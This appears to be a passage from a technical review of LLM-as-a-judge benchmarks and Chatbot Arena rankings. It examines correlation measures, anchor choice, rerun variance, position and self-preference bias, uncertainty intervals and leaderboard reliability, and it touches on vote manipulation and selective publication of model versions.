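Some studies report tau and others report Spearman correlations, so the figures need converting. If the benchmark's scores and the Arena's follow a bivariate normal distribution (two bell curves with a linear relation between them), both measures depend only on the ordinary Pearson correlation r:

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

Solving the first formula for r and putting the result into the second converts a tau to a Spearman correlation. In their 2026 study of anchors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an average tau of 0.48 on Arena-Hard v2.0. That gives r = sin(0.48 × π/2) = 0.68 and a Spearman correlation of 0.67, at the lower end of JudgeArena's range.

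Converting tau to a Spearman correlation is only approximate for short lists. GPT-4o's tau of 0.75 on AlpacaEval's prompts would convert to 0.92, but Gao and colleagues measured 0.88.

JudgeArena's correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 correspond to Kendall's tau values of about 0.48 to 0.58. With 20 models, about 40 to 49 of the 190 pairs would be in the wrong order. Arena-Hard had 19 pairs in the wrong order in April 2024, also with 20 models.

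Han and Kim found somewhat better agreement among nine models from mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. They had preregistered the hypothesis that the median judge would have a tau above 0.8 with the human ranking, even if it often disagreed with individual votes. The median tau was 0.67, with six of the 36 model pairs in the wrong order. Excluding the worst of the five judges would have raised the median to 0.78, still below 0.8.

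The votes clearly favoured one model in 23 of the 33 pairs with enough battles. The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, picked the same winner as the voters on 22 of the 23. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a statistically significant result on only 17 of them and agreed with the voters on 15, while GPT-6 Luna reached one on 14 and agreed on seven.

Agreement on 22 of 23 pairs is impressive, but the 23 leave out the hardest pairs. With about 120 votes per pair, the result is clear only when voters prefer one model by at least roughly 60 to 40, a gap of about 70 Arena points. In the ten closer pairs, the votes don't establish a winner, so they can't be used to check a judge.

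Gao and colleagues' study and Gera and colleagues' JuStRank both took their human rankings from the public leaderboard, so the judges and the voters saw different prompts. Han and Kim, and separately the JudgeArena team, had their judges decide battles on which people had already voted, so different prompts can't explain the disagreement they found.

### How low is a kappa of 0.17?

JudgeArena's kappas range from 0.11 to 0.17, compared with the 0.2 that its team reached when labelling 200 conversations by hand. That 0.2 is a fairer standard than the 0.6 that corresponds to GPT-4's 80% agreement in 2023.

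That sample is too small to show whether the person or the judges did better. The judges' kappas have a margin of error of about 0.03. If that margin comes from 2,000 verdicts, it would be about 0.1 for 200, so the human figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. That figure may also reflect just one person's verdicts. Kargi and Salinas, who both worked on JudgeArena, mention that one author re-annotated 200 Arena battles, which could be the same exercise. The comparison suggests only that a researcher predicts a stranger's vote about as poorly as a good judge does.

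Ties also lower kappa. In an older Arena release that Kargi and Salinas studied, voters called about 40% of battles a tie (apparently counting "both are bad"), while the judges called 13% to 47% of them ties. With ties included, the judges' kappas were 0.15 to 0.23. In battles where both the voter and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time, and kappa was 0.44 to 0.55. Much of the disagreement was evidently about whether two answers differed enough to pick a winner.

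Even then, much disagreement remains. Han and Kim cite a September 2026 analysis by the Arena's own team, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. When all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the models share preferences that voters don't have or single votes are very noisy, and probably both are true.

### Predicting an Arena rating from a judge's verdicts

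In a second experiment, Lushtaku and colleagues tried to predict the models' ratings, not just their order. They again sampled 2,000 battles among the 20 models and fitted the Bradley-Terry model twice, once to the human votes and once to Gemma-4-31B's verdicts. A model's two ratings differed by 54 points on average.

On the Arena's scale, a 54-point lead corresponds to winning 58% of the votes instead of 50%. The researchers call the approximation faithful and recommend it to developers who can't afford a live test. That seems fair for estimating a model's rough position. But an error of 54 points is larger than the 40-point gap between Qwen1.5-72B and the early GPT-4, so the approximation is a poor basis for ranking models with similar ratings.

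A rough calculation shows how often the judge-based ratings would put two models in the right order. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one model to the next. With an average error of 54 points, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 96 points. If one model is truly 20 points better than another, the judge-based ratings will put it ahead 58% of the time. This rises to 70% for a true gap of 50 points, 85% for 100 points, and 98% for 200 points. The ratings would order models correctly more often if the errors are partly shared, for instance if the judge exaggerates all gaps to the same degree.

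Lushtaku and colleagues also used the method on eight small open-weight models, with 1,000 judged battles for each. The estimates ranged from 357 for EuroLLM-1.7B to about 1,100 for Qwen3.5-9B, a gap large enough for even an imprecise method to detect. A developer would be more likely to want to compare models like the two versions of Olmo-3-7B. The version that reasons before answering scored 886 and the ordinary version scored 854, but their intervals overlap (845 to 912 and 807 to 881).

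These intervals overlap, and they account only for the random sampling of battles, not for the judge's errors. The reasoning version also scored higher on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and both versions of Arena-Hard, which makes the order more believable. But Gemma-4-31B was the judge in every case, so any bias it had toward one version's answers would have affected all the results.

### Why graded scores beat hard verdicts

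The 54 points come from a fit that uses graded scores. JudgeArena turns the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers into a probability:

P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 (s_A − s_B)))

Scores of 10 for A and 1 for B give A a 94% probability of winning, and scores of 10 and 9 give it 57%. The Bradley-Terry fit uses these probabilities in place of wins and losses. When the researchers counted both cases as a win for A, the average error was considerably larger.

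Kargi and Salinas examined the reason in more detail, using eight judges and 55 models from the older Arena release. The judges scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality, completeness and clarity, and saw every pair of answers in both orders. To simulate a new model, the researchers set aside all human votes on one model. They used the votes on the other models to find the best factor for turning score differences into probabilities, replacing JudgeArena's fixed 0.3. They then estimated the excluded model's rating from the judge's scores alone.

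The average error was 45.9 points with hard verdicts and 17.9 with graded scores. An error of 17.9 points corresponds to a win rate of 53% instead of 50%. Graded scores reduced the error for all eight judges, by between 39% and 73%.

The hard verdicts spread the ratings too far apart, placing the weakest quarter of the models 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to lost information. The median difference between the scores was only 0.61 points when two strong models met, compared with 1.54 when a strong model met a weak one, but a hard verdict counts both as a full win. The judge and the voter agreed more often when the difference was larger. They chose the same winner 53% of the time when the scores were nearly equal, and 85% of the time when they were more than four points apart.

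An additional test in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers ignored the scores and counted every win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25. The average error was then 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for graded scores in the same test. So most of the improvement seems to come from making the verdicts less certain, whatever the scores were. (The comparison flatters the constant a little, because the researchers picked 0.75 after seeing which value worked best.)

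This makes sense if a judge is more consistent than a crowd. If a judge prefers model A to model B in 80 of 100 battles, A leads by 241 Arena points. Human voters have varied tastes and sometimes click carelessly, so they might prefer A in only 65. Counting wins as 0.75 and losses as 0.25 turns the judge's 80% into 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%, a lead of 108 points.

A is ahead in both cases, so the correction changes the distances between models but not their order. Kargi and Salinas's results confirm this, since their Spearman correlations over the 55 models were already between 0.87 and 0.98 with hard verdicts, and graded scores changed them by about 0.01 at most. The smaller error is almost no help to a developer who wants to know which of two similar models people will prefer.

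The correction can also make the ranking worse if the scores carry little information. On a set of French battles, the two Qwen judges' score differences barely predicted which answer people preferred. Graded scores still reduced the average error, mainly by moving the ratings closer together, but the Spearman correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for one judge and from 0.81 to 0.58 for the other. The second judge changed its preferred answer in 47% of comparisons when the order of the answers was swapped. Developers can check for this warning sign without human votes.

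JudgeArena's error of 54 points is about three times as large as Kargi and Salinas's, even though both use graded scores. Kargi and Salinas's own test on the newer release had errors of only 17 to 31 points, so the newer models don't explain the difference. JudgeArena's smaller sample and fixed conversion factor may both contribute. With 2,000 battles, the human reference ratings are uncertain.

### Attaching an uncertainty range to the rating

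A developer wants to know how far a judge-based rating may be from the one human voters would give. The usual confidence interval gives only the range to expect if the same judge decided another sample of battles. Kargi and Salinas estimate the gap from the human rating with split conformal prediction, a general method that uses a procedure's past errors to predict how large the next one may be.

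The method needs a set of models that have both a human rating and a judge-based one. For each of them, the researchers calculate the difference between the two ratings and divide its size by the standard error of the judge-based rating:

S = |judge-based rating − human rating| / standard error

A value of 2 means the judge-based rating was off by twice its standard error. The researchers sort these values and pick one near the top as the multiplier q. For a target of 90% and 27 models, q is the 26th smallest value, since 0.9 × 28 is 25.2, which rounds up to 26. The range for a new model is its judge-based rating plus or minus q standard errors. If q is 2.5 and the standard error is 15 points, the range is the rating plus or minus 37.5 points.

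The range contains the human rating at least 90% of the time if the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it might as well have been drawn from the same pool. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the judge is biased. A bias that made past ratings wrong also makes q larger, which widens the range. The 90% is an average over all models, so the share can be lower for a particular group.

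To test this, Kargi and Salinas repeatedly split the 55 models at random, using 27 to find q and 28 to check the ranges. They also ran a more realistic test on the newer release, using only models and battles from before a date in May 2025 to predict the ratings of models that appeared later. The table gives the spread across eight judges for the random splits, and averages over five judges and three dates for the later models.

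| Test | Verdicts | Human rating inside the range (target 90%) | Median width of the range, in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | Hard | 89% to 98% | 132 to 261 |
| Random splits | Graded | 92% to 96% | 74 to 143 |
| Later models | Hard | 78% | 208 |
| Later models | Graded | 93% | 129 |

Graded scores make the ranges much narrower and also hold up better for later models. The ranges are still wide for choosing between closely ranked models. Each is 129 points wide, so two new models must be 129 points apart before their ranges stop overlapping, a gap at which the better model wins 68% of the votes. Requiring no overlap is a strict test, but even if the two errors are independent, telling the models apart would still take a difference of about 90 points (63% of the votes).

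The multiplier q also goes out of date. When Kargi and Salinas applied q from the older release to the newer one, the ranges contained the human rating only 71% of the time. Recalculating q on the newer release raised this to 94%, but that requires human ratings for a new set of models. Developers can therefore skip human votes on a new model only if someone keeps collecting them for other models.

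The strongest models are the hardest to predict. Graded scores put the top quarter of models 24 points too low on average, and the judges disagreed with one another most about these models. The 90% coverage figure is for all models together, so it would not reveal whether the ranges fail more often at the top of the leaderboard, as they could. Kargi and Salinas recommend checking coverage separately for models of different strength.

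## How much do the comparison model, the judge and its instructions change the ranking?

The comparison model, the judge and its instructions can each change the ranking noticeably, but most of today's disagreement with the Arena would remain even with a perfect choice of comparison model. On Arena-Hard v2.0, the choice of comparison model changed the rank correlation with the Arena (Kendall's tau) by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge, and the choice of judge changed it by about 0.18. Even rerunning the same judge with the same instructions moved one model four places in a ranking of 28.

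### Twenty-two models, each used as the anchor

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor, the model that the others are compared with. Five open-weight judges each compared the answers of all 231 pairs of models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. The researchers ranked the models using only the comparisons with one anchor, as Arena-Hard does, and using all the pairs. They then compared both kinds of ranking with the Arena's text leaderboard of 11 September 2025.

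With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau averaged 0.48 over the 22 anchors, so about 26% of model pairs were in the wrong order. The worst anchor was OpenAI's o3, with a tau of 0.32 (34% wrong), and the best was Qwen3 32B, with 0.58 (21% wrong).

| Judge | All pairs, no anchor | Average anchor | Best anchor | Worst anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 (Gemma 3 27B) | 0.31 (o3) |
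| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.58 (Qwen3 32B) | 0.32 (o3) |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.51 (QwQ 32B) | 0.30 (o3) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.50 (Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B) | 0.20 (o3) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.42 (Qwen3 235B) | 0.26 (o3) |

The best and worst values here come from the paper's lists of individual anchors. Its summary table differs slightly, giving 0.37 to 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3. The 0.19 drop reported in the text comes from those figures.

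The first two columns of numbers are almost the same, so running all 231 pairings instead of using a typical anchor would barely raise tau. It would still be far below the 0.80 that Arena-Hard v0.1 reached in 2024, so using an anchor doesn't explain most of the gap. Style control may explain some of it, since the Arena's default ranking probably included it by September 2025 and the researchers' rankings didn't.

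The best anchors did better than the all-pairs rankings, but with 22 to choose from, some of that is probably luck.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. That seems right for a bad anchor but is a little too strong for an ordinary one, because a range over 22 anchors will tend to be wider than a range over five judges, and because o3 is an outlier. Without o3, the range for DeepSeek-V3 shrinks from 0.26 to 0.20.

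### Why very strong and very weak anchors give little information

When two models are each compared with an anchor model instead of with each other, and both lose to it on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of them answered better. The judges' verdicts made o3 the strongest of the 22 models, and on about 500 of the 750 prompts no other model beat it. A very weak anchor also makes models hard to tell apart, because nearly all of them beat it.

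Suppose a judge compares each of 21 models with the anchor on one prompt and gives only wins and losses. If 10 models win and 11 lose, the verdicts separate 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs of models, or 52%. If only 2 win, the verdicts separate 2 × 19 = 38 pairs, or 18%. If none win, the verdicts separate no pairs. The anchor is most useful when it beats about half of the models, and even then almost half of the pairs stay undecided on any one prompt.

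The researchers call the share of separated pairs, averaged over all prompts, the anchor's informativeness:

I = (1 / (N × M(M − 1)/2)) × Σ over prompts Σ over pairs (a, b) of [v_a ≠ v_b]

N is the number of prompts and M is the number of models. v_a is the verdict on model a's answer compared with the anchor's, from −2 for a clear loss to 2 for a clear win. The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. Because there are five possible verdicts, the value of I can exceed 52%.

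With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness was highest for o3-mini (61%) and lowest for o3 (45%), followed by Llama 4 Maverick (51%), one of the weakest models. Differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well an anchor's ranking matched the all-pairs ranking. Even o3's 45% overstates how much its comparisons help the ranking, because part of it must come from prompts on which no model beat o3 but some lost by less than others, and the study's Bradley-Terry fit ignores the size of a loss.

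Arena-Hard's developers had already chosen o3-mini as the v2.0 anchor for hard prompts, which was a good choice for these 22 models. But whether an anchor is mediocre depends on the models it is compared with. In JudgeArena's tests, the small Qwen3.5-9B already won half of its v2.0 comparisons, so the same anchors are probably too weak for the strongest models of 2026.

The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.96 when the anchor was Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B, and 0.60 when it was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model. The second-worst anchor, with a tau of 0.78, was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one AlpacaEval itself uses.

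A developer can spot a bad anchor with a small test. Using only ten prompts and at least three models, the researchers estimated informativeness, and their estimates correlated at 0.86 or more with the values from the full benchmark. They also advise against using an anchor where it isn't needed. Comparing three models directly takes three comparisons, the same number as comparing each with a fourth model. A team that wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one should compare those two directly.

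### How many prompts does a close comparison need?

Suppose that model A does better against the anchor than model B on 55% of the prompts that separate them. The researchers calculated how many such prompts it takes for a sign test, which only counts who did better on each prompt, to detect A's lead. They used the usual 5% significance level and wanted an 80% chance of success. The standard formula is

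n = [ (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

where 1.645 corresponds to the significance level and 0.842 to the chance of success. For p = 0.55, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.05 gives 24.8, and squaring that gives 617 prompts after rounding up.

The benchmark needs 617 informative prompts. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts are informative, so it needs 1,372 prompts in total (617 / 0.45), but Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750.

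| A's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3-mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

So v2.0 is large enough to detect a 60 to 40 split with any of these anchors, but too small to detect 55 to 45 even with the best one. A test that also uses the size of each win lowers the total for an average anchor from 1,143 to 930, which is still too many. The calculation is also optimistic because it uses a one-sided test, which assumes the developer knew beforehand which model should be better. A two-sided test raises the 617 to 783.

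Comparing every model with a single anchor is cheaper than comparing all pairs, but it makes the ranking depend more on the number of prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average anchor needed about 600 prompts to agree with the Arena as well as the all-pairs ranking did. With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still much lower even with all 750 prompts.

### Running the same judge again

The judge's verdicts also vary when nothing in the set-up changes. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1, the default judge in the v2.0 software, compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 hard prompts three times on one day in October 2026. In each run, the judge followed the standard set-up. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the average of its two verdicts decided whether the prompt counted as a win, a tie or a loss. Yorke used a fixed version of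 GPT-4.1 and set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's output.

In three runs against o3-mini, GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, where 50 means the two models are equally good. The outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts from one run to another, but the score barely moved because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, the outcome shifted towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 prompts and towards o3-mini on 49.

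Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The changes were also concentrated on close calls. When a separate run had given an exact tie, 43% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had given a clear win.

A small change in score can change a model's rank on Arena-Hard because the scores are close together. When Yorke scored the three runs with Arena-Hard's own method, alongside the published results of 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, then 7th, then 11th again. Several of the models ranked near it are within about two points of one another. Yorke held the other 27 results fixed, so the ranks would probably change more if every model were judged again.

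The figure of 21.2% is high compared with a 2026 study Yorke cites, in which Krishna Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed. Yorke deliberately picked two models that score almost the same, which produces many close calls, and each outcome combines two verdicts, either of which can change. Models with scores further apart should give steadier results.

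### Changing the judge's instructions

Yorke then varied the judge's instructions in three ways. The judge used either Arena-Hard's criteria or a version that put accuracy first. It either explained its reasoning or gave only the verdict. Yorke either told the judge that the prompt came from coding assistance or gave it no description of the task.

Rerunning the same set-up changes many outcomes, so Yorke subtracts that effect. With the accuracy-first criteria, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the standard set-up. Rerunning the standard set-up changed 21.2% of outcomes and rerunning the accuracy-first version changed 19.3%, an average of 20.2%. Subtracting this average leaves 6.7 percentage points due to the new criteria.

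| Change to the standard instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first and verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 35.0 points |

Asking the judge for only a verdict had by far the largest effect, raising the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. The shorter prompt also left out the instructions to write an answer first and look for mistakes, so the lack of an explanation may not be the only cause. This judge was much more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but a judge can be consistent without being good if it calls nearly half the prompts a tie.

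Of the 500 prompts, 247 were mathematics questions, so the coding description was false for them. Most of its effect came from those prompts. On the coding prompts, Yorke couldn't distinguish its effect from that of an ordinary rerun.

A four-point drop is larger than the gaps between many adjacent models on the leaderboard, but it would change the ranking only if other models' scores moved by different amounts. An experiment with one pair of models can't show whether they would.

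### Changing the judge

In an earlier experiment in May 2026, Yorke kept the standard instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score changed by only 0.2 points, but 38.3% of the outcomes changed, 19.0 points more than when GPT-4.1 repeated the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points and changed 35.0% of the outcomes. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, compared with 0.76 between two runs of GPT-4.1. These comparisons are rougher than the October ones because Yorke ran each replacement only once and with somewhat different settings.

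Yorke had no human votes, so these numbers measure how much verdicts change, not which ones are right. He could check the answers to one programming prompt, because it included three worked examples on which to test the programs. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three. The standard judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win anyway in May, but preferred o3-mini's program when Yorke reran the judge in August. Gemini, Claude and the accuracy-first version of GPT-4.1 also preferred o3-mini's program.

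A model's general reputation for good judgement isn't much help in choosing a judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several collections of labelled answers. Their agreement with MT-Bench's expert votes varied only from a kappa of 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench is more relevant for predicting Arena votes, although its answers come from 2023 models.

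### When the verdicts go in a circle

Ranking models by their results against one anchor model assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A should beat B. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval's prompts, 20 models and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. In one version of the experiment, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B, so the ranking of these three depends on which model is the anchor.

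| Anchor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B | Claude 3 Opus |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yi-34B | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-72B |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5-72B | Yi-34B |

Every model comes first once and last once, and nothing in the verdicts makes one anchor more correct than another.

This cycle appeared when the judge saw each pair once, in random order, as in AlpacaEval. When the researchers instead averaged four verdicts per pair, two in each order, no cycles remained among the 20 models, but there were still smaller inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. Such differences affect the ranking when models are close. The researchers made 20 rankings, each using a different model as the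 comparison model, and on average any two rankings put only 61% of the models in the same place.

On single prompts, the judge's verdicts on three models were inconsistent 4.0% of the time when the models differed widely and 8.5% of the time when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the figure was above 20% in every case. Many of these inconsistencies aren't real contradictions. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, a judge might reasonably call both pairs ties and still prefer A to C. No longer counting near-even preferences as ties reduced the 8.5% to 2.9%.

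Xu and colleagues propose replacing the anchor with a tournament in which every model meets every other, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. With length control, this raised Kendall's tau with the Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, reducing the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. The improvement is small, much as in the later experiment with 22 anchors. Length control made far more difference, raising the anchor ranking's tau from 0.63 to 0.82. A full tournament also requires many comparisons. Their smaller version matches a new model only with opponents that seem about equally strong, so on a leaderboard of 20 it needs five opponents instead of all 20.

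### Position bias

A judge's inconsistent verdicts on three models mostly come from the order in which it sees the answers. With three similar models, the verdicts were inconsistent on 68 prompts, and on 67 of those the judge changed at least one preference when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often swapping the order of two answers changes the judge's verdict. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. One set came from six models of very different ability, and the other came from a single model so that its answers would be close in quality.

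| Judge | Verdict changes, answers from six models | Verdict changes, answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50 questions from each set) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures aren't quite comparable, because different people saw the two orders and their tastes may have differed. Still, they suggest that the best judges are at least as consistent as a group of graduate students. The right-hand column is more worrying for a developer comparing successive versions of a model, because the versions' answers will often be about equally good.

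These changes fell by 16% when the judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that judges' criteria otherwise vary from one pair to the next.

A judge's verdict can change when two answers swap places because its verdicts vary randomly or because it favors one position. To separate the two, Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Repeating the test in the same order wouldn't have revealed the bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3 8B, since both gave almost the same verdicts every time.

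The size and direction of position bias also depend on the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model consistently chose whichever summary came second in 273 cases and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in 794 cases and the first in one, although its bias on MT-Bench's answers was only 4.1 points. A developer therefore has to measure position bias on the benchmark's own prompts.

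Showing the judge both orders removes the bias on average, but the information is still lost. Imagine a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q. The winner changes whenever it picks the same position both times, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that a judge from Google's Gemma family changed its winner on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, which corresponds to a q of 0.88 in the formula. With such a judge, averaging the two orders produces a tie on most prompts and leaves very little information for ranking models.

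Grading answers one at a time, as MT-Bench does, prevents the order of the answers from affecting the judge, but the order of the items in its grading scheme can still affect it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering those items changed which answer ranked first 21% to 38% of the time, even for GPT-OSS 120B, the least biased judge in the study.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers, or those of models from the same developer. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias, because the judge prefers the same answer in either position. The bias is hard to measure, since the favoured models may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* therefore compared judges from four families (Gemma, Yi, Llama and Qwen) with a reference that gave each family equal weight.

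Position bias hid judges' preference for their own model families, so a judge can look fair mainly because its verdicts are inconsistent. If a judge picks an answer by its position, its verdicts in the two orders cancel out, and the pair adds nothing to the measured preference. When *Who Judges Matters* counted only the pairs on which a judge chose the same answer in both orders, the measured preference roughly tripled.

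The effect of a judge's bias towards its own style also depends on the comparison model. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the comparison model. If it favours its own style, most other models lose a similar number of points and their order hardly changes. OpenAI's other models write in a similar style, so they probably lose fewer points and rank too high. The official Arena-Hard v2.0 leaderboard may have the same problem on creative writing, where one Gemini model is the judge and another is the comparison model.

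Testing only for self-preference would miss some biases between companies. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models in Han and Kim's experiment. Using several judges from different companies should reduce such biases as long as the judges don't share them, but it does little to make verdicts more consistent. When Feng and colleagues combined three of the strongest judges, swapping the order of similar answers still changed 24.5% of the verdicts, compared with 25.0% for the best of the three alone.

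## How reliable is the Arena ranking itself?

The Arena is fairly reliable as a record of what its voters prefer, at least for models with thousands of votes and clearly different scores. It is less reliable as a fair contest between companies or as a measure of how good the answers are. A benchmark's ranking can therefore differ from the Arena's because the Arena's is wrong, or match it because both contain the same error.

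### How errors in the reference change a correlation

Random error in either ranking lowers the correlation between them. The size of the loss depends on each ranking's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models. If the errors in the two rankings are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_Arena × R_benchmark)

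where each R is a reliability. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the square root is √0.72, or 0.85. A benchmark whose judge had exactly the voters' taste would then reach a correlation of only about 0.85, and an observed correlation of 0.68 would correspond to a true one of 0.80. Statisticians call this loss attenuation. The formula applies to the Pearson correlation and roughly to Spearman's.

Random error in Arena scores usually lowers their correlation with a benchmark only slightly. After 3,000 votes, a model's Arena score has a standard error of about 5 points. For a group of similar models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the Arena's reliability is 30² / (30² + 5²) = 0.97. A benchmark with a standard error of 15 points has a reliability of 0.80, so its highest expected correlation with the Arena is 0.88. That maximum would be 0.89 if the Arena had no random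 error. With 1,000 votes per model, the Arena's standard error is about 9 points and the maximum falls to 0.86.

A bias that both rankings share raises the correlation between them but makes each a less accurate measure of quality. Suppose the models' quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, and the Arena and a benchmark each measure it with an independent random error of 10 points. Their scores have a correlation of 900/1,000, or 0.90. Now suppose the Arena's voters and the benchmark's judge both favor long answers, and that this preference is unrelated to quality and shifts the models' scores by a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between the rankings rises to 1,300/1,400, or 0.93, while each ranking's correlation with quality falls from 0.95 to 0.80.

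Tastes that an automatic judge shares with Arena voters are useful to a developer who only wants to predict votes. But they make high agreement with the Arena weak evidence that the judge recognises good answers. Style control partly corrects for length and formatting, but it doesn't correct for tastes that nobody has measured.

### How few votes can change first place

Even a small random error can decide the order at the top, where scores are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing two votes (0.003% of the total) from a set of Arena data changed the top-ranked model from one preview version of GPT-4 Turbo to another.

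A lead that two votes can overturn is effectively a tie, and the Arena lets models with overlapping confidence intervals share a rank. The result is more of a problem for measures such as Kendall's tau, which don't account for the size of a lead.

People can also vote dishonestly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that, in an offline simulation of the Arena, about a thousand false votes were enough to move a chosen model up or down the ranking. The researchers then worked with the Arena's developers on defences that, by their own analysis, make such an attack much more expensive. The simulation doesn't show whether anyone has tried this on the live site.

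### Testing many versions and publishing one

The best-known criticism of the Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of about 2 million battles and 243 models. Shivalika Singh led the work, and most of her co-authors are at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They say in the paper that they began the audit after noticing that the Arena seemed to show voters Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models.

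The researchers found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and then publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They counted another 16 from Meta on the Arena's vision leaderboard. They found none from academic labs.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because the highest score is probably a lucky one. On average, the highest of two scores is 0.56 standard errors above the true value, the highest of ten is 1.5 above, the highest of 27 is 2.0 and the highest of 50 is 2.25. With 3,000 votes per version and a standard error of 5 points, choosing the best of Meta's 27 versions would have added about 10 points to the score from luck alone.

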